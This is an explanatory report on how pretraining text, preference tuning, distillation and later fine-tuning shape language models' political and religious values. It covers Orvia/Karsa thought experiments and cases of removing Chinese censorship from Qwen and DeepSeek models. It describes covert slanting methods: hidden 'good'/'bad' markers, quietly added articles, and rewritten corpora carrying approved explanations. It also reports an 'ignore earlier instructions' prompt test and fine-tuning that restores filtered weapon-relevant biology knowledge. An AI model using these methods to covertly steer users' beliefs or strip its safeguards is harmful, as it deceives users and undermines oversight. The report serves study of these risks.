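Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request. By contrast, Tice and colleagues' filtered model did better than their unfiltered one, but the two teams removed different things and measured different behaviour. Both teams got their best results by adding text that showed the model what to do. Maini and colleagues added the new kinds of text in a fixed order, so we can't tell from the table how well moral education would work without the refusals.

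Rewriting can lose or distort facts even when the aim is to preserve them. One original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent talks about racism and kindness, but the printed excerpt doesn't mention Duluth or 1920. The trees aren't in the original and are wrong, since the mob hanged its victims from a lamp post.

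That is one example from a collection of 100 billion tokens, and the rewriter was a small model. Still, a rewritten corpus such as the one xAI has proposed could contain many errors of this kind. A government could also deliberately use the method to keep every event in its history but have a model add the approved explanation to each account.

Finally, the team inserted a special marker, or tag, at random points in harmful passages so that the model learned to associate it with harmful text. When the model writes, software can discard continuations that are likely to lead to the marker. With tagging included, the rate of successful harmful requests fell to about 8 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent when the team added tags only during fine-tuning.

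The idea goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which used models of only 124 million parameters. A classifier scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one based on its score. The model learned to predict both kinds of text. To get a polite answer, the user started the prompt with the "good" marker.

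This reduced the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The team also tried the method on private information, such as email addresses, and on untidy code. Deleting the worst documents also worked well, but it harmed the model's general ability more on two of the three tasks.

Korbak and colleagues got better results when they used the markers from the start. The score for private information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in only the second half, and 0.0023 with markers in only the last tenth. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from text added at the end, which suggests that the best timing depends on the method or the size of the model.

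A developer could use the same technique for politics by marking text from approved newspapers as good and text from opposition newspapers as bad. The finished model could reproduce both sides' views but would write like the approved newspapers by default. This might be an effective way to slant a model, since most users would never look for the markers. It would not hide a fact well in an open-weight model, because anyone who found the markers could start a prompt with the "bad" one.

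### From AI behaviour to politics and religion

There is some reason to expect political text to work the same way. Training uses the same process for a document about immigration as for one about AI, and Waight and colleagues changed a model's political answers with a modest number of news articles. But the effects may differ in size.

Tice and colleagues trained models on millions of documents about what AIs do, then tested them with prompts that begin by telling the model it is an AI. The documents therefore describe the role the model is asked to play. Political articles are usually about the world rather than about AIs, so a model could learn from them that Orvian newspapers call Karsa a province of Orvia without giving that as its own answer. Articles reporting that AI assistants describe Karsa as Orvian might have a stronger effect. A developer could easily test this, and could also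 quite easily do it in secret.

The effect of added text also depends on how much text on the same subject is already on the web. The web has few detailed accounts of an AI turning down a chance to gain power, so adding 5 billion tokens of them can easily dominate. It has an enormous amount about abortion and the existence of God, so the same number of tokens on those subjects would probably have less effect.

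Political slant is also harder to filter out than medical text. Medical text has its own vocabulary, but supporters and opponents of immigration use mostly the same words. If used as a filter, the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used would miss about two-fifths of left-leaning news articles. Removing a whole subject, as Tilde did with Russian text about war and history, is much easier, but it removes text from both sides.

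Finally, post-training normally pushes a model towards the same behaviour as the pretraining examples of AI behaving well. But many developers train their models to be balanced on political questions, which would push against a slanted corpus. The AI experiments can't show whether the corpus or the post-training would have the stronger effect.

### Testing political text from scratch

Ceron and colleagues found that ordinary filtering and curation have little effect on political content, so existing public corpora are too similar politically to answer these questions. Researchers would have to deliberately change the political mix of the pretraining text.

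For immigration, they could train models on five versions of the same corpus:

- the original text
- the original plus articles in favour of more immigration
- the original plus articles in favour of less
- the original plus neutral articles about immigration
- the original with as many articles as possible from one side removed, and other text repeated to keep the size the same

The neutral articles would show how much of any change comes from having more text about the subject. If the articles for and against pushed the model's answers in opposite directions, that would be good evidence that the articles' position caused the difference. Each version would need at least three training runs so that the researchers could tell a real effect from chance.

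That makes 15 runs. At 20,000 GPU-hours each and $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $600,000. Pretraining one model and making the changes only during midtraining would cost about $90,000. But the bad examples about AI had opposite effects after post-training depending on when the model saw them, so the cheaper experiment might lead to the wrong conclusion about pretraining. It would be sensible to run the cheaper version first, then repeat the most interesting comparison with full pretraining runs.

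The models' small size would be less of a problem here than in research on dangerous knowledge, because some sovereign models are about as small as those of Tice and colleagues, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5.

The models would have to write full answers to questions in many wordings, not just choose between two answers, and people with different politics should rate the answers without knowing which model wrote which. Factual accuracy needs a separate score, because a model might give the correct number of immigrants and still describe them with contempt. The researchers should also ask about subjects on which they didn't change the pretraining text, such as taxes, to see whether the slant spreads. They should run all these tests before and after giving the models the same post-training.

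An experiment on religion would also need to distinguish gains in knowledge from changes in values. A model trained on extra Catholic text may just become better at explaining what Catholics believe. Its values have changed only if it starts presenting those beliefs as true, or treating other people's beliefs less fairly, when the user hasn't asked for a Catholic view.

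## Experiments that change the preference data

Preference tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can test many versions of the data. For one part of *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), a team led from Kyoto University trained 297 versions of a single Llama model. The paper's experiments also deal directly with politics and religion.

### Where values enter a preference pair

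A preference pair starts with a prompt, and the choice of prompts determines which subjects the tuning covers. One or more models then write candidate answers. Raters, who may be people or other models, compare the answers using the developer's instructions. If several people rate the same answers, the developer needs a rule for settling disagreements.

Suppose ten Orvians compare two answers about the Karsa valley. Seven prefer the answer that calls it Orvian, and three prefer the one that mentions both countries' claims. If the developer takes the majority vote, the dataset gets one pair, which favours the Orvian answer. If the developer keeps every judgement, it gets ten pairs, three of which favour the two-sided answer. If the developer discards pairs on which raters disagree, perhaps to get rid of careless ratings, the dataset gets no pairs about Karsa.

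People can disagree even about which values an answer expresses. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) asked people which of four values, such as honesty or curiosity, each of a set of model-written answers expressed. Three people labelled each answer, and in 46 per cent of cases no value was picked by all three.

The raters' instructions matter too. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, a language model rated answers for qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people judged which answer was more helpful or less harmful. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on each dataset, then gave them short stories about awkward situations. In one, somebody asks for an opinion on a cake that the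 speaker privately thinks deserves one star. The models chose which of eight phrases the speaker would say, and the team used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Models tuned on UltraFeedback gave more weight to being informative, while those tuned on HH-RLHF gave more weight to being kind.

### How DPO learns from a pair

DPO adjusts the model's weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss, averaged over all the pairs:

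loss = −log σ( β × [ log( πθ(y₁|x) ÷ πref(y₁|x) ) − log( πθ(y₂|x) ÷ πref(y₂|x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, y₁ is the chosen answer and y₂ is the rejected one.
- πθ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x. The θ stands for its weights.
- πref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from just before DPO began.
- β is a strength setting, often 0.1.
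- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The part in square brackets is the log-ratio gap, which measures how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The figures below are for an invented pair about the Karsa valley.

| Answer | Log-probability before DPO | Log-probability now | Change |
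|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: "Karsa is a province of Orvia" | −20 | −17 | +3 |
| Rejected: "Both countries claim Karsa" | −12 | −14 | −2 |

Before DPO, the model and the reference are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. After training, the gap is 3 − (−2) = 5. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.622, so the loss falls to −log 0.622 = 0.474.

The chosen answer is now about 20 times as likely as before, but the rejected answer started so far ahead that it is still about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. DPO rewards movement away from the starting point, so a model that starts with a strong preference can change a lot and still have that preference.

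The formula also shows what happens when raters disagree. Suppose they split 60–40 over these two answers and the developer keeps every judgement, so the data contain the pair in both directions. The average loss is then lowest when σ(β × gap) equals 0.6, which with β at 0.1 is a gap of about 4. A model that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up giving the majority's answer about 58 times as often as the minority's. In general, DPO's loss is lowest when the model's original odds are multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, here 1.5¹⁰. SFT's loss on the same mix is lowest when the model gives the two answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time. DPO therefore pulls towards a far more lopsided result, though training often stops before it reaches either target.

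Bhatia and colleagues found that a larger β changed a model's stances more, although in theory it should keep the model closer to its starting point by making DPO's target gap smaller. A larger β also makes the push from each pair stronger at the start of training, and a short run may end before the model gets near the theoretical target.

### How GRPO differs

DPO uses pairs that someone prepared in advance. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt during training, and a program or another model scores them. GRPO then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

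The model therefore learns only from answers it already gives. If it writes eight answers about Karsa and all eight call the valley Orvian, they get similar scores, and comparing them teaches the model little. DPO can still push the model towards a two-sided answer that it would almost never write on its own.

### Why ordinary preference data barely changes a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues tested saved copies of Llama and Qwen models from throughout post-training and found that SFT sets most of a model's stances, with most of the change coming early. When the smallest Llama model trained on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became no more neutral but 15 points more supportive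 of immigration.

The two datasets differ in the same way. In WildChat, 72 per cent of the examples related to the test questions were neutral, while in Alpaca 67 per cent were supportive. People mostly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could easily give a model a view on immigration without noticing.

Preference tuning on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then had less effect. Across abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO on UltraFeedback moved the share of supportive, neutral or opposing answers by at most 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes from preference tuning minimal, which is a little too strong, since SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model, raised support on climate change by 27 points.

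Counts by Arora and colleagues help explain why ordinary preference pairs have so little effect. In four preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, they identified the pairs in which only one answer expressed a particular value. When that value was honesty, raters had chosen the answer expressing it only 45 per cent of the time. For 13 of the 15 values, the figure was between 45 and 52 per cent, so the pairs showed almost no consistent preference for or against those values. The exceptions were deception and violence, which raters rejected more than 60 per cent of the time. A small Mistral model labelled the values, and human checks found its labels fairly reliable for honesty but poor for empathy.

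To test pairs with a clear difference in values, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO made the stance the model had learned in SFT much stronger when it rewarded that stance, but moved the model only part of the way when it rewarded the opposite one, as in the worked example about Karsa. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement method that penalises the model for departing from its starting point, changed the model's stance very little in either case.

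Murthy and colleagues found that the starting model mattered more than the dataset or the tuning method. Their Qwen model put more weight on being informative than their Llama model did, whichever dataset they used, and the two didn't converge during tuning. They suggest pretraining may be responsible, but both models were already finished assistants when the experiment began, so Alibaba's and Meta's post-training could equally explain the difference. Either way, standard preference data probably won't replace the values of an assistant that someone else has built.

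### Mixing two groups' opinions

The Kyoto-led team tested what happens when post-training data favour one group's opinions over another's. It used questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center, keeping those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions comparing Democrats with Republicans, 156 comparing college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and 104 comparing evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

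The team trained the models on half of the questions, each in 25 wordings, and held out the other half to test whether a slant would spread to new questions. For each pair of groups, they made eleven versions of the data, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. This share determined how often that group's answer was the example to imitate in SFT, the chosen answer in DPO (where each preference pair contained both groups' answers), and the rewarded answer in GRPO.

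The team trained Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both methods in either order. Every stage before the last used a 50–50 mix, so the slant came from the final stage.

Two scores measure the result:

- **Agreement** is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's majority answer.
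- **Amplification** is how far the model's agreement score exceeds the first group's share of the data, if that share is above half. If the share is below half, it is how far the agreement score falls short of it.

For example, suppose 70 per cent of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the model gives the Democrats' answer 84 times, the Republicans' answer 14 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement score is 84 ÷ 98 = 0.86, and its amplification is 0.86 − 0.70 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

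The table gives the average amplification, in points, across the three models and three pairs of groups. It leaves out the 0, 50 and 100 per cent mixes, so the highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |

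On the covered questions, the models exaggerated the slant in the data in 44 of the 45 combinations of sequence, model and groups. The exception was Qwen3 on the education questions, with DPO as the last of three stages.

The negative figures for new questions mean that the slant was weaker than in the data but still present. As the favoured group's share rose from 30 to 70 per cent, the models also gave that group's answers more often on new questions. Beyond that range, the effect levelled off. A ministry that tuned a model on a hundred political questions would therefore probably also shift the model's answers to other political questions, but less strongly.

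The training sequence mattered more than the model or the pair of groups, and the two sequences that end in GRPO produced the weakest amplification. The team suggests this may be because GRPO loses its training signal once most of the sampled answers agree. DPO makes a model more confident, so the sampled answers would vary even less in a GRPO stage that follows it.

Some of the amplification comes from the agreement score, which counts only the model's most likely answer. If 70 per cent of a question's wordings came with the Democratic answer, a model that learned the mix perfectly would give that answer a probability of 70 per cent, but the question would count as wholly Democratic. When the team repeated the analysis using the probabilities of all the options, amplification fell for every sequence, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear. The larger figures apply to software that always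 takes the model's most likely answer. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random would give the minority's answer more often.

The survey questions may also overstate how far the groups disagree, because two groups can have different majority answers even when their members' opinions are distributed almost identically. And the models only had to pick a numbered option, which is a very different task from writing an essay on abortion. Within those limits, the finding is fairly robust, since amplification persisted when the team changed the random seed or the wording of the prompts, mixed in unrelated training tasks, or started from models already trained as assistants.

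The team also trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in the SFT and DPO examples, each time arguing for an answer the team had assigned. These models still picked up the slant in the data but exaggerated it far less. Their agreement scores stayed close to the mix in the data, so a 70–30 mix produced answers split roughly 70–30.

### Restoring balance

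The same team then tried to remove a political slant. It took eleven versions of Llama 3.1 that had gone through SFT on different mixes of Democratic and Republican answers, and trained each one further on all eleven mixes.

Whatever the model's original leaning, a second round of SFT on some mix between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic brought it to equal agreement with both parties.

DPO on a balanced mix left the models close to where they started. This follows from the loss formula, because with a 50–50 split the loss is lowest when the model's relative preference between the two responses hasn't changed from its starting point. Balancing a strongly Republican model required DPO data with a clear majority of Democratic choices. A developer's assurance that it used balanced preference data is therefore weak evidence that the finished model is balanced.

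For some models, no mix worked when the training included GRPO. Combining GRPO with DPO was usually the least effective approach. With GRPO as the last of the three stages, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen3 models and 8 of the 11 OLMo 2 models never reached balance. With DPO last, 3 Llama models, 7 Qwen3 models and no OLMo 2 models failed to reach it. GRPO has little effect on a model that never gives the other side's answer, which may explain the failures, but the team didn't test this.

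Developers therefore face a trade-off. SFT exaggerates a slant in new data, but a developer can easily correct that slant with more SFT. The sequence of SFT, DPO and GRPO exaggerates a new slant the least but preserves an old one the most.

Two models with the same leaning can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. The team prompted Democratic-leaning models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the Republican majority's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched 14 per cent of their Democratic answers, while those that had been neutral after the first stage switched 39 per cent.

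A reversed political leaning can be fragile. In models with three stages of training, fine-tuning on just 40 examples of the other party's answers, all to different questions, flipped about a quarter of the answers if the leaning had stayed the same throughout, but 62 to 83 per cent if later stages had reversed the original leaning. A test of the finished model alone wouldn't reveal this difference.

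### Passing a slant on through unrelated tasks

Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. The Kyoto-led team tested whether a political or religious slant would pass to the small model even if the answers were about other topics.

The teachers were pairs of Llama 3.1 models with opposite leanings, such as one that favoured Democrats' answers and one that favoured Republicans'. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three sets: school mathematics problems, exam questions on many subjects, or puzzles about which noun a sentence refers to. The team then trained three smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on those answers, with no survey questions in the training data.

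The students picked up their teachers' leanings. On average, students agreed with the first group more when their teacher favoured that group than when their teacher favoured the second group. This was true for every type of task, pair of groups, student model and teacher training sequence, and also on survey questions that the teachers had never seen. The effect was strongest for religion and for teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO, and weakest for the Qwen student.

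The exam questions cover the humanities and social sciences, so they may contain some political content, but this is much less likely for arithmetic. The comparison shows only that two students with opposite teachers differ from each other, not that either one is strongly partisan. Still, if a political leaning can pass through arithmetic, searching the training data of a model with a teacher, such as SEA-LION, for political text might not reveal what the model learned.

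### Rewarding one value at a time

A developer may want to strengthen a general trait, such as honesty or neutrality, rather than a position on an issue. Arora and colleagues did this by reusing existing preference data. For each of their 15 values, they took the pairs in which only one answer expressed the value and swapped the labels where raters had rejected that answer. The datasets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. The team then used DPO to tune eight open-weight models on each dataset.

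The models came to express the chosen value more often, along with related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Tuning for positive values made the models safer. But tuning for any value, positive or not, also made them more validating and sycophantic, and their language more human-like. A ministry that tuned a model to be more open-minded could therefore also make it too quick to agree with its users.

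Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured such side effects on a larger scale. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Several matter for political answers, such as using neutral terms, making the strongest case for each side, and keeping quiet about personal political opinions. They then labelled pairs from six public preference datasets by which answer better followed each value. The datasets had too few suitable pairs for 17 values. For each of the other 49, the team tuned four Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models on 4,000 pairs, after a round of SFT on examples unrelated to any of the values.

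The team tested the models in situations where two values call for different actions. Its score is the change in how often a model behaves a certain way after tuning, divided by the largest possible change in the same direction. Suppose a model uses neutral terms in 40 per cent of the relevant situations, and tuning it for honesty raises that to 70 per cent. The score is (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. If the rate fell to 20 per cent instead, the score would be (0.2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.4 = −0.5.

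Tuning for a value consistently strengthened that value, but the value's description barely helped predict what else would change. The similarity between two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much tuning for one affected the other. The correlation rose to 0.45 when the team instead compared the model's internal activity as it wrote answers that followed or violated each value. No such similarity measure could have reached a correlation above about 0.89, so even the better method left much of the effect unpredicted.

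This is a problem for anyone who writes a charter for a model and expects the principles to work as written. For example, a developer who rewards neutral terms might make a model less willing to state well-supported facts, and would have to test for that separately. It may help to choose principles that a model already treats as related. Liu and colleagues tuned a Qwen3 model on 64 sets of six values. When a conversation contained an inserted reply that violated the values, the models trained on more closely related sets tended to return to their values more often. The correlation was moderate, at 0.43, and comes from a single base model.

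### Choosing preferences more fairly

Collecting preferences from a wider range of people won't help much if the answers they choose between are nearly the same. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only ever writes secular replies, the data can't record this difference.

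The team, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, one answer was balanced and two took opposite sides, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or self-expression against economic and physical security. The fourth was a Llama model's usual reply. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the average was near the balanced answer.

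The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's scores. When the team drew sets of four answers from one model, as developers often do when they collect preferences, only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values.

Collecting answers from more models didn't solve the problem. The PRISM dataset combines answers from 21 models with ratings by people from 75 countries, but standard tuning methods still had trouble learning traditional values from it. Apertus 1.5, whose developers used 24 models to write candidate answers, could have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues got better results with a simple change: they asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of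 sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and all the tuning methods they tried then learned the less common values more successfully.

They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagreed as well as which answer they preferred overall. The dataset still covers only five countries, none of them in Africa or the Middle East.

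Even perfectly representative data can produce a model that gives only the majority's view. Suppose one in five Orvians belongs to a Telandic-speaking minority that prefers the two-sided answer about Karsa, and everyone else prefers the Orvian one. A majority vote among raters would remove the minority's view from the data. Keeping every judgement would preserve it, but DPO with β at 0.1 would still push the odds of the Orvian answer toward 4¹⁰, or about a million, times their starting value, so the model would almost never give the minority's preferred answer.

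Majority rule is a reasonable way to settle many questions. If most people prefer shorter emails, the others can ask for longer ones and lose very little. Majority rule is harder to defend on religion or disputed land, where people who never see the other answer may not know to ask for it. Offering raters a good balanced answer could help, since Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences centre on balanced answers. A model could also adapt to each user, but it might then only tell people what they already believe. Building a separate model for each country doesn't solve the problem, because the majority in Orvia would still outvote the Telandic speakers.

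Developers can also ask the public to write the principles that guide the ratings. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The two organisations favoured rules with support across the participants' opinion groups, and trained a model on the result. This gives minorities some protection, because a rule they strongly oppose is unlikely to pass. But the most divisive questions are the least likely to produce a rule that everyone accepts. If Orvia tried this, its developers would probably get no agreed principle on Karsa and would have to decide for themselves what the model should say.

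## Whether later training can undo the shaping

Once Orvia publishes its model's weights, it can't stop a university in Teland from training the model further. Whether the university can undo Orvia's shaping probably depends on what Orvia did. A refusal should be easy to remove, because the model still contains the answer. If Orvia kept a fact out of the training text, the university would have to find that fact and train the model on it. A slanted description of the valley might be the hardest to undo, because the university might not notice it.

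### Why fine-tuning can wear off

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model therefore tends to slip back towards its pretraining behaviour when someone trains it further. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

One experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model backwards through its fine-tuning than forwards. Researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on example answers and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the difference was only 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721). This may simply be because less-trained copies give more predictable answers, which would be easier for any model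 to imitate.

Another experiment is closer to what someone with downloaded weights might do. The team trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given the most examples in the first stage started with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lower than the others'. The scores then levelled off, as we would expect if the models had returned to roughly where pretraining left them.

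In a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models fell faster at first. Among copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, those with more pretraining also fell faster at first.

Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a model as a compressed version of its training text. In their theory, further training worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

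pretraining tokens × loss of fit to pretraining text ≈ fine-tuning tokens × loss of fit to fine-tuning text

In theory, if a model is pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 15 million, further training would disturb its fine-tuned behaviour about a million times as much as its pretrained behaviour. That ratio is unrealistic because the theory assumes the model learned all the text together, while real training happens in stages and the latest text tends to have extra influence.

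None of these experiments involved politics, but the Kyoto-led team found a similar result with survey answers. If a model's political leaning was a recent reversal of an older one, 40 new examples could flip most of its answers.

A ministry that only fine-tunes a foreign model should therefore expect later training to weaken the values it added sooner than those the model learned in the foreign developer's pretraining. If a bank later trains the ministry's model on customer-service conversations, the model could lose some of the ministry's preferred answers without anyone intending it. The same reasoning applies to refusals that Chinese companies add after pretraining.

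### Removing refusals from Chinese models

A model that refuses or evades a question often still has the relevant knowledge, as tests of DeepSeek-R1 by Qiu and colleagues suggested. In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. According to eWeek, when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original model restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed how China might retaliate against American companies.

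The Hugging Face page for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human raters and language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. Perplexity presents *R1 1776* as free of censorship.

Outside testers found exceptions. A tester who posts as xlr8harder gave several models 50 politically sensitive requests, such as one for an essay on China's internet censorship. R1 1776 refused many of those written in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of the 70-billion-parameter version, one of them compressed by storing each weight less precisely. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen Square, and the full copy refused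 none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's online service used the compressed copy. The extra training had apparently been only just enough to stop the refusals, since rounding the weights brought them back.

A more recent case is Interpretic AI's edited version of Qwen3.8-27B, released on 31 October 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes the company's test, which used 145 political questions in Chinese from an earlier academic study. Another language model classified 98 of the original model's answers to the 113 sensitive questions as censored, compared with 4 of the edited model's. Interpretic hasn't disclosed which model it used to classify the answers or whether a person checked the results. It warns that a full answer may still be wrong. As of 1 November, the article had found no independent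 replication.

Other teams report similar drops. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a retrained version of the same Qwen model, and the company Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. *Refusal Steering* (2025) instead adjusted the internal activity of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which still refused dangerous requests.

| Who changed the model | What the test counted | Before | After |
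|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic | Censored answers to sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Nous Research | Answers in English that adopted the Chinese state's account | 22% | 0.9% |
| Hirundo | Answers with censorship, bias or propaganda | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| *Refusal Steering* | Refusals of sensitive questions about China | 92% | 24% |

Each figure in the table comes from the team that changed that model. The tests also measure different things, which is probably why the same original Qwen model scored 87 per cent on Interpretic's test and 22 per cent on Nous Research's. Outsiders can check Nous Research's result most easily, because the company published its questions, judging instructions and scoring scripts.

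The retraining can take little compute. *Arete-27B* (2026), an article on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Nous Research used only supervised fine-tuning, on about 53 million tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that takes about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly 1/14,000 as many as Latam-GPT's continued pretraining. This estimate excludes the compute used to produce the example answers, which came from a stronger American model called Inkling.

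Later training does not always undo the shaping. The model card for *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, a hobby project, reports that training on one dataset brought the previous Qwen generation to 18 correct answers out of 18 on subjects China censors. The same data raised Qwen3.8's score only from 10 to 12, and the model still failed the questions on Tiananmen. Interpretic and Nous Research got much larger changes from the Qwen3.8 generation, so the small gain is more likely due to the hobbyist's method than to any special resistance in the model.

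### Putting missing facts back

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long such gaps in knowledge last. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8 per cent of pretraining documents and 9 per cent of midtraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects.

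The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier post-training methods. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

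Each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the text dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also concede that 10,000 training steps isn't much for a determined opponent.

Restoring a political fact should usually take much less work. Learning virology takes thousands of documents, but the Karsa ruling is a single decision, and Teland would readily supply the full text, newspaper reports and school lessons about it. Knowing what to restore is harder. A Telandic university would look for the ruling at once, but a foreign company that downloaded the model to write travel guides might never have heard of the tribunal.

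O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well when the prompt supplied the missing facts this way. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the passages, but no safeguard worked when the team combined passages with fine-tuning. Connecting Orvia's model to a search engine could therefore undo the filtering, unless the search engine also excluded the ruling.

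To test whether a false account would last better than a gap, the team added machine-written documents with false biology during midtraining. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and suspect that the documents didn't add up to a coherent set of false beliefs. A government would find it much easier to keep one invented ruling consistent across thousands of articles, so this result gives little reason to expect that its attempt would fail too.

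Nous Research's results show why it helps to score facts separately from slant. For each of its 803 questions, the company listed two to four facts that a good answer should contain. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 5 without being told which model wrote them. Retraining almost eliminated answers that adopted the Chinese state's account, but the average fact score rose only from 2.32 to 2.98, compared with 3.96 for Inkling.

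The remaining gap is not necessarily due to censorship. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, adopted the Chinese account in only 0.5 per cent of answers but had a fact score of 2.58. Models of this size may not know many details of Chinese laws and news reports. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because an answer that contradicted any listed fact scored 0. Some of the rise could therefore come from the model no longer contradicting facts, rather than learning new ones.

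### Slant that remains when the refusals are gone

A model that answers every question can still answer with a slant. In tests of nine open-weight models, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that slanted answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government were far more common than refusals. Qwen3.5-9B replied to all 16 sensitive prompts, although two replies were short, official-sounding scripts. Its answers got the highest possible score for slant.

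*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) tested how removing a model's refusals affects its slant. It compared an Nvidia model and a Qwen model with "uncensored" versions that hobbyists had edited to stop them refusing. The models judged statements about Taiwan and other subjects in English, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified characters used in mainland China. The Chinese wording was the same in both scripts.

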